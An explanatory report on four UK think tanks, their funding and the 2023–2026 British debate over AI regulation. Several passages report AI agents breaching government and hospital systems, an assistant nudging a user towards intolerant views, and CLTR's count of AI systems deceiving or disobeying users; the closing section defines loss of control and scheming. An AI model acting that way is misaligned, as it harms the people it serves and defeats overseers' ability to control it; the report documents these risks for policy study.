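# UK think tanks on AI policy: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Tony Blair Institute and the Institute for Government

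## The four institutes, their funding and the policy they argue about

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and the Institute for Government (IfG) are research bodies in London that try to influence how the British government handles artificial intelligence. Ada wants laws to protect people from the AI systems already in use. CLTR wants the state to prepare for catastrophe. TBI presses for public services, government and firms to adopt AI quickly. The IfG studies whether central government departments and their civil servants can deliver what ministers promise. None of the four has formal power, and their influence depends on ministers, officials and MPs choosing to listen, so their funding has become part of the debate.

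### The four bodies

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, founded the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with a first commitment of £5 million over five years, and is still its main funder. Ada aims to make data and AI work for people and society. It commissions legal analysis, surveys public opinion and advises government directly. Its *AI in the public sector*, for instance, called for an immediate review of AI across government and suggested that the technology department might control what other departments spend on AI.

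David Sainsbury, a former Labour science minister, founded the Institute for Government (IfG) in 2008 and is its main funder, through his Gatsby Charitable Foundation. The institute is non-partisan and mostly leaves the aims of policy to politicians. Its staff study how government works, including its budgets, procurement, skills and the age of its computers. In a commentary on AI in Whitehall, the IfG noted that the main database of criminal records dates from 1974. Select committees use this kind of knowledge. According to a UK Parliament transcript, MPs asked Nick Davies, an IfG programme director, how much technology the state buys, a figure the Treasury does not separate out.

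Angus Mercer, a former civil servant, set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) around 2020. CLTR describes its mission as resilience to extreme risks, meaning global threats that could devastate lives and economies, such as an engineered pandemic or the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Its founders thought that governments always deal with urgent problems before important ones, so CLTR offers officials "extra hands" as well as reports, from an office in Whitehall. Its listed inspirations include some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for problems that are large, neglected and solvable.

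TBI is much larger than the other three institutes. Tony Blair founded it in 2016, nine years after he left Downing Street, and it works as both a think tank and a consultancy to governments. *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, puts its staff at more than 900, in at least 45 countries, and its 2023 turnover at $145.3 million. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of the better-known British think tanks, had incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24. Like the other institutes, TBI publishes reports, but it also briefs ministers in private and has lent staff to government departments.

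### From the white paper to the cabinet committee

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed neither an AI law nor an AI regulator. Ministers asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and competition, to apply five principles within their own fields:

- AI systems should work safely and reliably, and resist attack
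- organisations should be open about when they use AI and how it reaches its results
- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine people's legal rights
- someone should be clearly answerable for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles had no legal force, but ministers kept open the option of later requiring regulators to have regard to them. Ada objected early on that much of the economy has no regulator to apply this sector-based approach.

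Sunak dealt separately with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. He created the AI Safety Institute to test these models around the time of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. No statute requires developers to let AISI examine their models, so it relies on their consent.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to change that with binding regulation, meaning enforceable legal duties, for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the intention in vaguer words but listed no AI bill, and Keir Starmer's government never introduced one. It concentrated on adoption instead. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and took forward all 50 of his recommendations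 on data centres, public data and the use of AI in government.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy since 2023. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that by 22 July peers were demanding to know what this meant for AI funding and strategy. Much of the earlier think-tank advice, including Ada's suggestion about spending controls, is therefore addressed to a department that no longer exists. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under Starmer, kept the job and gained a seat in the cabinet.

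A series of reports in early autumn 2026 described AI agents attacking government systems abroad, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, issued a widely read warning. By mid-September a government spokesperson had conceded, in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". When Ahmed (2026) asked about Coxon's warning in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He was more worried about cyber attacks and the spread of biological and chemical know-how than about human extinction.

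Narayan still saw no need for a statute. At Labour's autumn conference he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there anyway. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, compared this argument with the views of lawyers, and the copyright claim looked weak. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, not a ban. A bigger difficulty is that the models that worry people come from abroad. Getty Images abandoned its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A restriction on training in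 Britain offers little protection against a system that an American company trains at home and sells to British customers.

The government's position softened within weeks. On 12 October the minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The same day he told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to secondary legislation. Smith (2026) criticised it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that the clause would let ministers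 inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish refusal, wherever a model counts as a critical supplier to an essential service such as energy.

Smith's larger complaint was that Britain is too dependent on foreign models to risk annoying the people who make them. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures only partly support her argument. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have had other causes, and the rate in the heavily regulated EU was just four percentage points higher.

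MPs drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

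Burnham responded at the end of the month, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions prime ministers. He read from a letter in which AISI had warned him that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He put forward four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on these principles in a "Manchester Compact", and Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had also put £500 million into cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

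Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the third principle, independent testing before release, should stay voluntary in Britain, because a country that legislated alone might lose access to the best models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared AISI would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. In Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds said that dealing with those risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Britain would keep relying on sector-by-sector oversight. The white paper's central choice therefore stands nearly four years on, and the cyber bill is the most likely route to a partial exception.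 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Larry Ellison and the independence of TBI

Larry Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021, more than fifty times what Nuffield set aside to start Ada. Ellison founded Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing and has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. Geoghegan and colleagues, who published these figures, also interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously. Several described joint retreats with Oracle and pressure to promote technology to governments that had more basic problems. One former senior adviser called TBI and Oracle "inseparable" on technology policy. The reporters did not suggest that anything illegal had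 happened.

Their British evidence is a series of overlaps between TBI's work and Ellison's views or Oracle's business. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that NHS data was valuable but too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a paper on a national data library in which it also called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented". In an August 2024 paper, TBI had found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and had called the alternative, run by Oracle's rival Palantir, controversial and slow to progress. TBI also proposed linking the records of the NHS, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, all of which are Oracle clients.

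Some of these items are weaker evidence than others. Oracle has won hundreds of government contracts, so almost any set of large departments would be its customers. Complaints about fragmented NHS data are also much older than Ellison's donations. The comparison with Palantir is harder to dismiss, because an institute that relies on donations from one supplier's founder was judging that supplier against a competitor.

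A change in TBI's work abroad is also suggestive. TBI offered technology support to one in five of its client countries in 2020, before the first large gift, and to more than four in five in 2022, after it. The pandemic could account for some of the rise, since vaccine programmes needed data systems. On the other side, the government's ten-year health plan took up two TBI ideas for NHS data, a single gateway for researchers and a host outside the NHS, but the government chose Wellcome, a medical research charity, as the host.

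TBI rejects the charge. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", and a spokesperson said that TBI does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other provider. The institute adds that Ellison is one of many major funders. These replies address whether anyone at TBI has bent advice to suit Oracle. Critics such as Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, object to TBI's position as an adviser funded by Ellison. She told the reporters that what is good for Ellison may not be best for the NHS. In the ordinary sense, an adviser has a conflict of interest whenever its funder stands to gain from the advice, even if the adviser doesn't give way. On that definition, TBI has one each time it advises on public data.

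The matter grew more pressing in February 2026, when the Treasury appointed TBI to a panel of outside experts on AI in the public sector. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reports that members would advise on spreading successful pilots across departments, examine individual programmes and make recommendations on the government's overall approach, in time for the next spending review. James Murray, then chief secretary to the Treasury, wanted "hard truths" from them. The panel also included IBM and the British AI company Faculty, both of which sell to government. TBI defended its funding before this appointment, and a promise to ringfence donations does not settle whether an institute with such a backer should help the Treasury decide where to invest.

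TBI's representative at the first meeting was Laura Gilbert, its senior director of AI, who had previously led an AI team inside government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* had already reported that TBI hired her and seconded her straight back to her old job, a possible loophole in the rules that stop former civil servants from lobbying old colleagues. Gilbert said that she had returned only briefly to hand over her team, and described the arrangement as a secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, which Ellison also funds. TBI also paid Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked in DSIT on the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

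There is some oversight of moves in the other direction. Sir Matthew Rycroft, the former top official at the Home Office, had to seek advice before he took a commission from TBI. The Civil Service Commission's *Establishing an independent consultancy and commission with the Tony Blair Institute* (2026) records that the advice came with conditions.

### The other three

The same test gives milder results for Ada and the IfG. Nuffield sells nothing to government and has no product that an AI law would help or harm. Ada depends on Nuffield alone, so the foundation's priorities limit its work, but it would be hard to name a company that profits from its conclusions. The IfG's main patron, Sainsbury, served in Blair's government and has been a large donor to Labour. That could matter when the institute judges a Labour government's record, but it has little bearing on findings that other people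 can check, such as those about old computers or missing procurement data.

CLTR's case is less simple because part of its money comes from the state. AISI has funded its monitoring of incidents in which AI systems deceive or disobey their users. CLTR calls itself independent and promises government "genuinely impartial thinking", but it also urges ministers to build up the state's capacity to deal with AI emergencies, and AISI would be at the centre of that work. A rising count of incidents therefore helps both CLTR's argument and AISI's standing. Neither has anything to sell to departments, so the interest is weaker than Oracle's, but it bears directly on the evidence. CLTR's introductory page does not list its other funders.

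## The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for binding AI law

*Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute four months after the white paper, sets out what the sector-based approach would need to protect people. Its argument rests on three tests: whether the white paper's principles reach every part of the economy (coverage), whether regulators and other watchdogs have the powers and money to apply them (capability), and whether protection arrives before risky systems become part of everyday services (urgency). The institute thought the plans fell short on all three, but it did not ask ministers to abandon the approach.

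### The gaps and the 18 recommendations

Finance and medicines had the best coverage, because both have strong regulators that set rules before a product reaches customers. Ada found much weaker protection in recruitment and employment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, and in policing and education, where supervision is uneven. Central departments administer benefits and look for tax fraud with little direct regulation, and retail has no regulator of its own. In these areas people rely on general laws, mainly the UK GDPR, which governs the use of personal data, and the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination.

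Regulators also have different powers. Auditing an AI system requires access to its code and data, which not all regulators can demand. Some had warned the government that they might "lack the statutory basis" to consider the principles at all. Many look at technology only when someone sells or uses it. That works badly for foundation models, the general-purpose systems, such as GPT-4, on which other firms build their own products. The developer is often the only company that can fix a fault in the model, but the regulator may have power over only the firm that bought it.

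Ministers expected the first version of their framework in mid-2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the matter was more urgent, because by then companies would have built foundation models into many products and bad practice would be harder to correct.

The most important of the 18 recommendations were:

- a pilot of an AI ombudsman, a single place for people to take complaints about AI
- a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, backed by progress reports to Parliament, because a regulator could satisfy a bare duty with a sentence in a strategy document
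- a common set of powers for regulators, including the power to set requirements for developers before release
- clearer liability rules, so that large developers cannot use contracts to push legal risk onto the smaller firms that use their models
- mandatory reporting by developers, which could include notice when they begin a large training run

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted more money for regulators. In the briefing that accompanied the report, it pointed out that regulating fields such as aviation, medicines and civil nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and it expected regulating AI to cost a similar amount.

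The ombudsman would have cost little by comparison. Ministers were already planning an advice service and a testing scheme for businesses, and Ada noted that citizens had no equivalent. Regulators must balance several interests, whereas the ombudsman would represent the person with the complaint and tell government which harms were occurring. But the Financial Ombudsman Service, one of Ada's models, decides disputes impartially, and a body that represents one side can't easily judge the case as well.

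### A worker's route to redress

Ada commissioned the law firm AWO to test the government's plans on three hypothetical cases: software that manages shifts at work, a lender that analyses biometric data in mortgage applications, and a chatbot that advises benefit claimants for the Department for Work and Pensions. AWO rated the protection at each stage.

| | Workplace shifts | Mortgage | Benefits chatbot |
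|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is redress practical? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the shift software gives a warehouse worker fewer and less predictable hours. Her employer had to comply with the UK GDPR and the Equality Act before switching it on, but those laws don't address every harm in the case and don't stop the employer from using the tool. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) might step in afterwards on data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) on discrimination. AWO thought this unlikely, because both regulators cover the whole economy with limited powers, staff and information. They had also "not always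 made full use of the powers they have".

The worker therefore has to seek redress herself. She first has to find out that software set her hours, and employment law's rules on pay statements help a little with that. Then she needs a legal claim. If the software treated her worse because of her sex or race, she can go to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act. If she loses her job and counts as an employee, the Employment Rights Act may help. If the employer misused her data, she has to bring a civil claim, which is slow and expensive. But if the software has only made her job worse, none of these laws gives her a claim.

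The mortgage applicant is better off at the end of the process, mainly because the Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints for free and without lawyers. This is good evidence for the ombudsman Ada proposes, but an ombudsman would leave some problems unsolved. The applicant still struggles to discover that an algorithm harmed him, so he may never complain. The warehouse worker would need a new right as well as somewhere to take her case, which is why Ada also asked for a review of the underlying law.

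AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a bill loosening Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricted important decisions taken entirely by computer. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later revised the same article, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* explains. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, concluded that workplace rules still leave the harms of management by algorithm "largely unaddressed", and offered eight options for new regulation. Neither study measures how many workers this affects, and AWO's cases are hypothetical, showing only what the law would allow an employer to do.

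### From an ombudsman to a regulator

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute mostly wanted to strengthen existing regulators, with at most a "backstop" for areas that had no regulator. Its later work moved towards calling for a regulator with control over the models themselves.

The Ada Lovelace Institute took the first step that December with *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew lessons for foundation models from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a new drug in America must first give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, and the agency can refuse. Ada favours this approach because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before the public bears the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because a drug trial tests a treatment for a particular condition, whereas a foundation model has thousands of uses that its developer may not foresee. A regulator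 could require tests for known dangers, but it could not approve a model as safe in the way the FDA approves a drug for asthma.

Two years later Ada turned to AI assistants that can act for their users. *The Regulation of Delegation* (December 2025) again used AWO's legal analysis, this time of four scenarios, and AWO found significant gaps in all four. In one, described in Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, an assistant gradually reinforces an ideological stance until its user's views become more intolerant. According to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025), Ada concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection". That is somewhat stronger than the underlying analysis. The law firm Wiggin quotes a passage in which Ada accepts that some legal coverage exists,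 but calls it "an awkward fit" and uncertain. Political persuasion is also hard to legislate against, since a law against shifting someone's opinions would cover a great deal of ordinary speech.

In May 2026 Ada asked in its report *Measuring Up* whether existing safeguards work. Horton (2026) summarises the report in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. Ada argued that policymakers had produced many principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments but had paid much less attention to whether these had any effect, so departments could deploy AI faster than anyone could evaluate it. This is a fair criticism of the white paper, but it also applies to Ada's own proposals, because nobody has yet measured whether a dedicated AI regulator reduces harm.

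Ada nevertheless called for one in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene after release when someone identifies a harm.

Ada credits AISI with world-class technical skill but bases its proposal on AISI's lack of power over companies. Because AISI relies on consent, a company with something to hide can refuse testing. Even when tests find a danger, the company decides whether to fix the fault, delay the release or carry on. For an earlier study, Ada researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, academics and testing firms. They concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace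 Institute* reports that they wanted other forms of oversight alongside the tests.

Under Ada's plan, AISI could still lose its early access to American models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI itself should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Ada's proposal for a separate regulator only partly meets this objection. If the regulator acts on AISI's findings, companies will know that anything they show AISI could lead to restrictions. But a regulator with a legal right to test models would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, as long as they still wanted to sell in Britain.

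### How Ada and TBI read public opinion

Ada's political argument is that voters want these laws. Its 2023 report drew on a nationally representative survey about 17 types of AI, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision, and 54% chose clear explanations of how AI works. Asked who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 41% named an independent regulator. This was the most common answer overall, though 18-to-24-year-olds were more likely to name the companies that develop AI.

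Ada reported much higher numbers in a December 2025 press release, *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). In a nationally representative sample, 89% supported an independent regulator for AI and 91% thought fairness important. The 2023 question asked who should take responsibility, with companies among the possible answers, while the later figure measures support for a regulator as such, so the two results don't show that support has doubled. Few people would oppose independent oversight or fairness when an interviewer asks about it directly. The 62% from 2023 is better evidence, because respondents were saying what would change their own feelings about AI.

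In TBI's poll of about 3,700 adults, also from 2025, 38% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy, 20% saw it as an opportunity, and roughly four in ten chose neither. TBI treats this distrust as an obstacle to adoption and wants government to overcome it by showing people the benefits. Ada thinks distrust is a reasonable response to weak protection, which it wants government to fix. The two polls can't settle the disagreement, because a person who fears for the economy may want a new law, a better public service or a guarantee about jobs.

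It is also unclear how much voters care. In Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*, Andrew Strait, then an associate director at Ada, said that most people do not rank AI as a priority, but that "suddenly people really care" when researchers ask about its use in health, social care or benefit decisions. His remarks suggest that a minister could ignore AI regulation for years with little political damage, until a scandal in one of those services. Ada's polling has at least given Parliament an argument against the government. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer who wanted an AI bill quoted Ada's verdict that the government was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

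### The government's defence

Narayan gave the fullest defence of flexibility in February 2026, to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He first argued that the law already applies to AI. Data protection, equality and human rights law bind an organisation whether it uses AI or simpler statistics. Regulators check compliance after release, and AISI adds expert testing before release. He thought that "static forms of regulation" might not suit such a fast-moving technology, and preferred to identify particular harms and legislate for those.

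Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before anyone used it. He pointed to the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 data Act, and said that most other regimes work after the event. Computer Weekly reported from the regulators' own evidence that month that the ICO, the EHRC and the communications regulator Ofcom have no power to refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. AISI does not fill this gap because it tests frontier models, and it would probably never examine the warehouse worker's shift software.

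Existing law does apply, but that doesn't answer AWO's finding that people struggle to use it. The law also has limits. In a written answer in March, included in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd cited the Human Rights Act on behalf of the government. As Chakrabarti had pointed out to Narayan, that Act applies only to public authorities. Narayan correctly replied that equality law covers private employers, but it helps only people who have suffered discrimination.

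Narayan's best example of flexibility was chatbots. Ministers found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and sought powers in another bill to bring them in. Government can act fairly quickly when it knows about a specific harm. This approach works less well for harms that victims can't see, such as bias in a mortgage algorithm, because no one brings them to a minister's attention.

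The strongest growth concern is that regulation would keep the best models out of Britain. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the source of the figures on delayed releases, found that Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one leading model, Claude 3 Opus, but that was from March to May 2024, before the EU's AI Act came into force. The evidence that regulation would do much harm in this way is therefore thin, although Britain is a smaller market than the EU and companies might be readier to skip it. Ada's own growth argument is that a confusing patchwork of rules raises costs for businesses and discourages adoption. This is plausible, but Ada did not put a figure on it.

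### The Joint Committee sides with Ada

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded by Narayan. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee had heard of AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and others that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Like Ada in 2023, it objected that developers can pass liability to less powerful customers who are less able to prevent harm.

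Ada helped bring about this agreement. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director of law and policy, told the committee in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", as Computer Weekly reported. The UK Parliament transcript of that session also records criticism of the promised government bill as too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. But the committee consulted widely, taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions, with witnesses from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the regulators. Its members include Conservatives and Liberal Democrats as well as Labour politicians.

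On some points the committee went further than Ada. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, sets out its 20 recommendations, which include:

- prior approval for any system that poses a high risk to human rights
- due diligence by every company in the supply chain, with duties that depend on its role
- a duty to tell people when an AI system with significant effects is in use, and to explain its purpose
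- bans on subliminal techniques, the inference of emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data

The committee's prior approval requirement would cover software for hiring or managing staff, whereas Ada's July proposal concentrates on the underlying models. The committee would also ban the development and provision of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. This is the hardest recommendation to put into practice, because a regulator would have to decide in advance which models could escape control, and Ada's work on evaluations suggests that tests alone would not be enough.

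The government had two months to respond and missed the 14 November deadline. On 1 December ten campaigners and academics, from organisations including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project, complained to Burnham that he had still not replied. Their letter, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), asked for a bill with mandatory duties on developers and users, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator, and no exemptions that weaken protection. It also asked Burnham to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed. Ada did not sign the letter. Five days later Reynolds said that testing before release should stay voluntary, which amounts to rejecting compulsory checks on developers but leaves most of the committee's recommendations unanswered.

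## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience on extreme risks and AI emergencies

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on events so large or so fast that redress afterwards, such as an ombudsman offers a mortgage applicant, would do little good. In 2021 it mostly wanted a few million pounds for experts and risk managers. By 2025 it wanted ministers to have emergency powers over AI companies. In 2026 it began publishing its own evidence, a count of cases in which AI systems deceive or disobey their users.

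### The lesson CLTR drew from Covid

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) argued that Britain had prepared for the wrong disaster and would do so again. Before Covid, the National Risk Register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100 people, and the government's plan for pandemic flu did not provide for a lockdown. Because the next catastrophe might not be a disease, the report urged ministers to prepare for extreme risks in general while voters still remembered the pandemic. The term covered disasters that could kill perhaps a tenth of humanity, and those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of the second kind at one in six over the next hundred years.

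Their financial argument was that prevention is cheap. They cited an Institute for Government figure that Covid had cost the government more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. On that basis, a programme costing £8.3 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a Covid-sized loss by about one in 36,000. A competent team could plausibly do that, but nobody could measure such a small change. The same calculation would also justify almost any inexpensive precaution, so it gives the Treasury little help in choosing between them.

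*Future Proof* divided the dangers of AI into three kinds. Misuse is using AI to do harm, such as by faking videos to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and they become more serious as AI spreads into vehicles and power grids. Structural risks come from AI's gradual effects on society, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. Ord and his colleagues thought existing AI, used widely enough, could contribute to all three. They treated a future system with human-level abilities and goals different from ours as an extreme risk in itself.

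Their five AI recommendations were modest by comparison. They asked for a unit to track progress in AI research and a scheme to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service. They also wanted regular stress tests of government computer and AI systems, from development to retirement, with friendly hackers trying to break in. On defence, they wanted Britain to promise to keep AI out of the systems that command its nuclear weapons, because automation makes an accidental launch more likely. They also wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of autonomous weapons, which set the required level of machine understanding so high that no weapon in development anywhere would have met it.

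The largest item in the risk-management plan was a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign each extreme risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. Small units in departments would do the daily work, and an independent institute, answerable to Parliament, would check it. Ord and colleagues accepted that this might create another Whitehall silo, but argued that the main failing was that no single person was accountable for risk across government.

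### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation in 2021 | Yearly cost | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | AISI has tested frontier models since 2023 |
| Bring in technical experts | £1.5 million | AISI and other government teams hired AI specialists |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | No estimate | In 2022 ministers promised human political control of nuclear weapons, without ruling out AI |
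| Stress-test computer and AI systems | £200,000 | AISI tests companies' models, and two pilots used AI to find flaws in government systems |
| Redefine autonomous weapons | No estimate | A Lords committee was still asking for a workable definition in 2023 |
| Provide free computing power for safety research and socially useful projects | £35 million | In 2023 ministers put £300 million into computers for AI research of all kinds |
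| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer and reform risk management | £8.3 million | The government created a Head of Resilience with a weaker role |

The government did most to meet CLTR's requests where they matched what ministers already wanted. AISI goes far beyond the small monitoring unit proposed in *Future Proof*, but Sunak founded it after ChatGPT had made AI a topic for summits, and he had many other advisers. The computing money supported his industrial policy as well as safety research. The 2022 promise on nuclear weapons allows AI to analyse warnings or recommend a response, the sort of involvement that worried CLTR, as long as a politician makes the decision.

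The evidence that people connected to CLTR had influence is stronger than the evidence that *Future Proof* did. Jade Leung, who contributed to the report's AI chapter while on CLTR's board, later became AISI's chief technology officer. A Lords committee called for a government Chief Risk Officer six months after the report appeared. Neither fact proves that ministers acted because of the report, and they chose an alternative to a Chief Risk Officer.

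### Powers for an AI emergency

CLTR's next major proposals dealt with how to respond to a crisis once it had begun. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker describes CLTR's report of 25 September 2025, which examined whether Britain was ready for AI security incidents such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or deliberate misuse. CLTR wanted ministers to be able to compel AI companies to hand over information and to restrict access to a model in an emergency.

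At the time ministers had no power designed for either purpose. The main general emergency statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is an awkward substitute. It allows ministers to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. They must show that the need is urgent, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid. Officials who wanted to use them against an AI company based in California would have to draft the regulations during the attack and then persuade the company to comply.

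Suppose AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, begin to break into hospital networks. Officials first need to know which model is behind the attack, whether someone directed it, and whether other copies are doing the same elsewhere. The developer's logs may hold the answers, but the hospitals don't have them. With a power to compel information, officials could demand the logs within hours. Otherwise, they may have to wait for the developer to come forward. In a recent Australian case, the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal that its agents had breached the Medicare systems. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Narayan thought a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable".

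Restricting access is harder. The mildest order would make the developer close certain accounts or switch off one function, and the most severe would withdraw the model from Britain. But an attacker abroad could keep using the same model against British hospitals, because only the developer or its home government can withdraw it everywhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which users download and run on their own machines. And if hospitals depend on the model, switching it off could add to the damage. The power would therefore work much better against a dangerous system running inside a British organisation than against an attack from outside.

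Some peers have taken up the idea and called for emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The headline refers to the reply that British firms must also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. That would make a shutdown less disruptive, though it would take years and do nothing about a foreign attacker.

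### How the Observatory counts incidents

Governments need to notice an AI emergency before they can use emergency powers. CLTR published a prototype of its Loss of Control Observatory on 2 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. One route to it is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share, making it harder to stop.

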